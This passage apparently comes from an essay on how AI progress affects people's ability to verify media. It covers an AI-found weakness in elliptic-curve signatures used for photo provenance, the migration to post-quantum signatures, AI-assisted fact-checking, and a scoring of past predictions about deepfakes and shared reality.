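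Cryptographers immediately tried to work out which algorithms were weak. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". In an elliptic-curve scheme, the private key is a secret number, and the public key is the point produced by adding a fixed starting point to itself that many times. Computers can do this quickly, but working backwards to the secret number should take about 2^128 steps on a 256-bit curve. Valsorda noticed that the NSA's guidance still allowed larger curves and RSA in some roles. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less convinced, because the agency's earlier guidance had specified the same larger options before anyone knew of a new attack.

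Later evidence favours Valsorda. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced on 3 December that the browser would stop trusting certificate authorities' keys on the 256-bit curve P-256 from 15 March 2027. Certificate authorities are the organisations that vouch for websites' keys. Tangermann's *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the weakness affects a "weaker version" of elliptic-curve cryptography. How much easier the attack makes forgery is still secret.

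Provenance records use the same family of signatures. Docs.rs' *Enum c2pa::SigningAlg*, a page of programming documentation, lists the algorithms that the C2PA standard allows. They include Ed25519, which uses a 256-bit curve, and ES256, which normally uses P-256 and also appears in Content Authenticity Initiative's *Getting a signing certificate*. The standard also allows RSA and larger curves, but Docs.rs lists no post-quantum scheme. If Valsorda is right, AI has weakened signature schemes that news organisations and device makers can use today to show where a picture came from.

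A practical attack would let a forger calculate a private key from the matching public key. The forger could then sign a generated picture of a flood as if it came from a newspaper, and viewers' software would report a valid record. The forger could also backdate the picture by years. C2PA records can include a time signed by a separate authority, but that helps only if the authority's signature is still secure. Archives could protect genuine pictures by having them timestamped again with a post-quantum signature before forgers can use the attack.

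The replacement, ML-DSA, is ready and suits photographs well. It is the main post-quantum signature standard, and each signature takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256. The extra size is a nuisance for websites that send several signatures with every connection, but it is negligible for a photograph of several megabytes. AI has also tested this scheme. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on the mathematics behind it. One describes how a quantum computer could attack it more efficiently, but Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack would still need far more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three papers support the scheme's security.

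This is the clearest case so far of AI progress weakening a check that better fakes could not defeat. The people who found the problem already had a remedy. Whether the public loses anything depends on whether companies replace the old signatures before somebody else finds the same attack.

### How stronger AI could help people check

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider how AI could both harm and help collective reasoning. They list "epistemic disruption" among the grand challenges of an intelligence explosion, alongside AI takeover and highly destructive technologies. They ask readers to imagine a century of progress compressed into a decade, without human decisions speeding up to match. American newspapers took about fifty years to make manipulated news pictures uncommon. In the compressed decade, fifty years of technological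 change would take five, but editors would still have to meet, argue and agree on rules.

The forum essay *Beware epistemic collapse* builds on MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper but is more pessimistic. It predicts that an intelligence explosion would leave the vast majority of people confused, misled and powerless over the future unless somebody acts to prevent it. Prevention may be possible, because the AI systems that could mislead people could also do much of the fact-checking.

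Fact-checkers can investigate only a small share of the claims online because each check may take hours. They look for the earliest copy of a picture, compare the buildings with maps and phone people who were there. AI could do much of this for every widely shared clip. Suppose the audience for a fake clip of a mayor doubles every ten minutes. During a one-hour check, the audience would grow to 64 times its original size, but during a ten-minute check it would only double. A warning would still have to reach the people who saw the clip, but there would be far fewer of them after the shorter check.

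AI can also find the software flaws that intruders use to take over accounts. Defenders have some advantages, since they have the source code, can test it before release and can fix a flaw for all their users at once. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes an August letter whose signatories want organisations to use this "defenders' window" to repair weaknesses that have built up over years. The signatories, who include companies that sell this AI, also predicted more attacks, and more complicated ones. HAWK is an example of how defenders can use the window, because AI found the scheme's weakness before anyone depended on it. Old phones and cameras are harder to protect, since somebody has to install every repair or replace the device.

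Signed channels also require no skill from the viewer, because a phone can check a post-quantum signature instantly. Ferrara recommends moving from "artifact-based trust" (believing what looks authentic) to "process-based trust" (believing what arrives through a secure procedure). Residents would then ignore how lifelike the mayor looked and check whether the warning had arrived through the city's signed emergency channel. Such channels could work well for official announcements, election information and payments while the rest of the internet stayed unreliable. They would do less for people outside the institutions that run them. Ferrara warns that people without lawyers, specialised tools or verified identities may find it harder to get their evidence accepted.

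AI's ability to check claims may improve more slowly than its ability to make them. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), cryptographer Matthew Green warns that AI models are much better at producing results that merely look real than at producing real ones. He considers the HAWK attack in Anthropic's July announcement easy to verify because anyone can run the program and see whether it recovers the key. Another result in the announcement was harder to verify. Claude took a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct.

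Some claims online are easier to check than others. If an AI checker identifies the bridge in a video, it can display a map and a dated photograph for the user to compare with the video in seconds, but if it rates an anonymous witness as probably honest, the user has no comparable test. Stronger AI should therefore help most with events that leave several public traces and least with footage such as that of an unidentified soldier on an unknown road.

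### Who gets strong AI first, and who believes it

In the December cryptography case, defenders seem to have found the weaknesses first. Anthropic and OpenAI reported them to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. A criminal group with the same model could have kept the weaknesses secret and started forging signatures. But the defenders' lead may be short. According to Tangermann's account of the New York Times report, Anthropic knew of the weakness by October and OpenAI reproduced it in November. If a second company could catch up that quickly, a third probably can too, and the joint statement notes that American laboratories are not the only ones. Early recipients are also not all purely defenders, since an intelligence agency that knows of an unpublished weakness could use it to forge signatures as well as to protect them.

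Institutions then have to act on the warning. Google gave certificate authorities and websites 102 days, a deadline it can enforce because Chrome will show visitors a full-page warning. Anthropic and OpenAI moved the migration of their own systems up from several years away to the first half of 2027. This suggests that large technology companies can move quickly when they see a serious threat. No company has similar power over all the world's cameras, courts and newsrooms, and Hurst notes that some government equipment has to run for decades. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the ability to replace an algorithm quickly as a better measure of readiness than faith in any single algorithm.

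The pace of AI matters most here. If photographers replaced their cameras every six years and attacks improved ten times as fast as they do now, each camera would face sixty years of progress in attacks at today's pace. A camera that could accept new signature software would be much safer, provided the update arrived before the attack.

People also have to believe the AI checker, and have good reason to. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments suggest that a persuasive explanation is poor evidence that a checker is right. Using several checkers would help less if they shared the same blind spots, as the four models tested on legal photographs did. Somebody could also tamper with a checker before it reached its users. Ferrara describes how, in 2025, attackers uploaded AI models containing malicious software to a major sharing site. A checker that linked to the waterworks' readings, so that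 a resident or a rival newspaper could look at them, would be safer to rely on than one that only labeled the clip fake.

Even a reliable fact-checker might not produce agreement, because voters who distrust the company behind it could reject its verdicts. A takeoff could then make the truth easier to establish for anyone willing to check, without reducing public disagreement about it.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

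Several people have predicted that nobody would be able to tell what was real, and some gave a date. Their predictions were mostly more accurate about what the technology would do than about its consequences.

In February 2018, the technologist Aviv Ovadya warned BuzzFeed News of a coming "infocalypse" and asked what happens when "anyone can make it appear as if anything has happened". He feared "reality apathy", in which people exposed to endless misinformation give up trying to find out what is true. The premise has largely come true, since ordinary people can now generate a realistic video from a written description. The apathy is harder to assess because Ovadya gave no date and no measure of it. The experiment with readers of the Süddeutsche Zeitung suggests the opposite, at least for people who already have a source they value. Ovadya was also trying to prompt people to act, so his forecast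 could seem wrong later because people heeded it.

Hao Li, a pioneer of digital faces, made a more precise forecast in September 2019, when he told CNBC that deepfakes which appear "perfectly real" would be accessible to everyday people in "half a year to a year", or by September 2020. Deepfakes did improve, but video took longer than he predicted. A deepfake of the Ukrainian president was still clumsy in March 2022. By 2024, people were close to chance at distinguishing real video from video made with publicly available tools, so Li's date was probably off by about three or four years. Still pictures of invented faces came closer to meeting his deadline, since generators from 2021 made faces that most untrained viewers took for real. Li's forecast is easier to score partly because he made no claim here about elections or public trust.

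The best-known estimate comes from a 2022 Europol report on deepfakes, which said that unnamed "experts" estimated that "as much as 90%" of online content "may be synthetically generated by 2026". This wording is almost impossible to refute, because "as much as 90%" covers any lower share and "may" allows for a higher one. Many people repeated it as a prediction that the share would be about 90%. That prediction was wrong for web pages, about a quarter of which AI had written or edited by August 2026, and nothing suggests that it was right for the internet as a whole.

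Music and culture critic Ted Gioia set the shortest deadline for society as a whole in *Our Shared Reality Will Self-Destruct in the Next 12 Months*. His "best guess" was that people had "another 12 months to enjoy some degree of confidence" in their shared sense of reality. The essay appears to date from 2025, so those 12 months are over or nearly over. Gioia also wrote that "all reliable ways of validating truth will soon be gone". If "soon" meant the same 12 months, that prediction was wrong, because in 2026 investigators could still compare footage with satellite images, and anyone could trace the words of the AI-generated Chuck Schumer to a real interview.

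The rest of Gioia's forecast cannot be scored because he did not say how to measure confidence in a shared reality. He was more perceptive about how people would adapt. He noted that employers were returning to in-person interviews and teachers to handwritten exams, and he imagined "custodians of reality" who would confirm that events had happened. These are examples of the process-based trust that Ferrara recommends. They are also reliable ways to verify some facts, which makes a total collapse less likely.

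Each of these forecasts could have been written so that it might clearly fail:

| Forecaster | A version that could have been tested |
|---|---|
| Ovadya, 2018 | By the end of 2025, twice as many adults as in 2018 will say they avoid the news because they cannot tell what is true |
| Li, 2019 | By September 2020, viewers will score below 55% on a mixture of real videos and deepfakes that amateurs made with free software |
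| Europol's experts, 2022 | AI will have generated at least 80% of a random sample of the items people view online in 2026 |
| Gioia, about 2025 | Within 12 months, the share of adults who deny that well-documented events happened will rise by 20 percentage points, averaged over ten events chosen in advance |

Ferrara's own predictions are closer to this standard. He expects people to rely more on authenticated channels, institutions to spend more time and money on verification, public figures to dismiss evidence as fake more often, and corrections to take longer. He gives no numbers or dates, but researchers could measure all four.

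The prediction about corrections is the most useful because the opposing argument implies the opposite. The time between a false clip's first appearance and a widely accepted correction should grow if AI mainly helps forgers and shrink if it mainly helps people check clips. Researchers could measure this delay every year for the hundred most-viewed false clips, although they would miss any fake that nobody exposed.

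A change in that figure would not show that a takeoff had caused it, since ordinary progress also makes fakes cheaper and checking faster. To separate the two, forecasters would have to write down in advance how they expect the figure to change if AI progress stays at its present pace and if that pace triples. None of the four forecasts includes that comparison.
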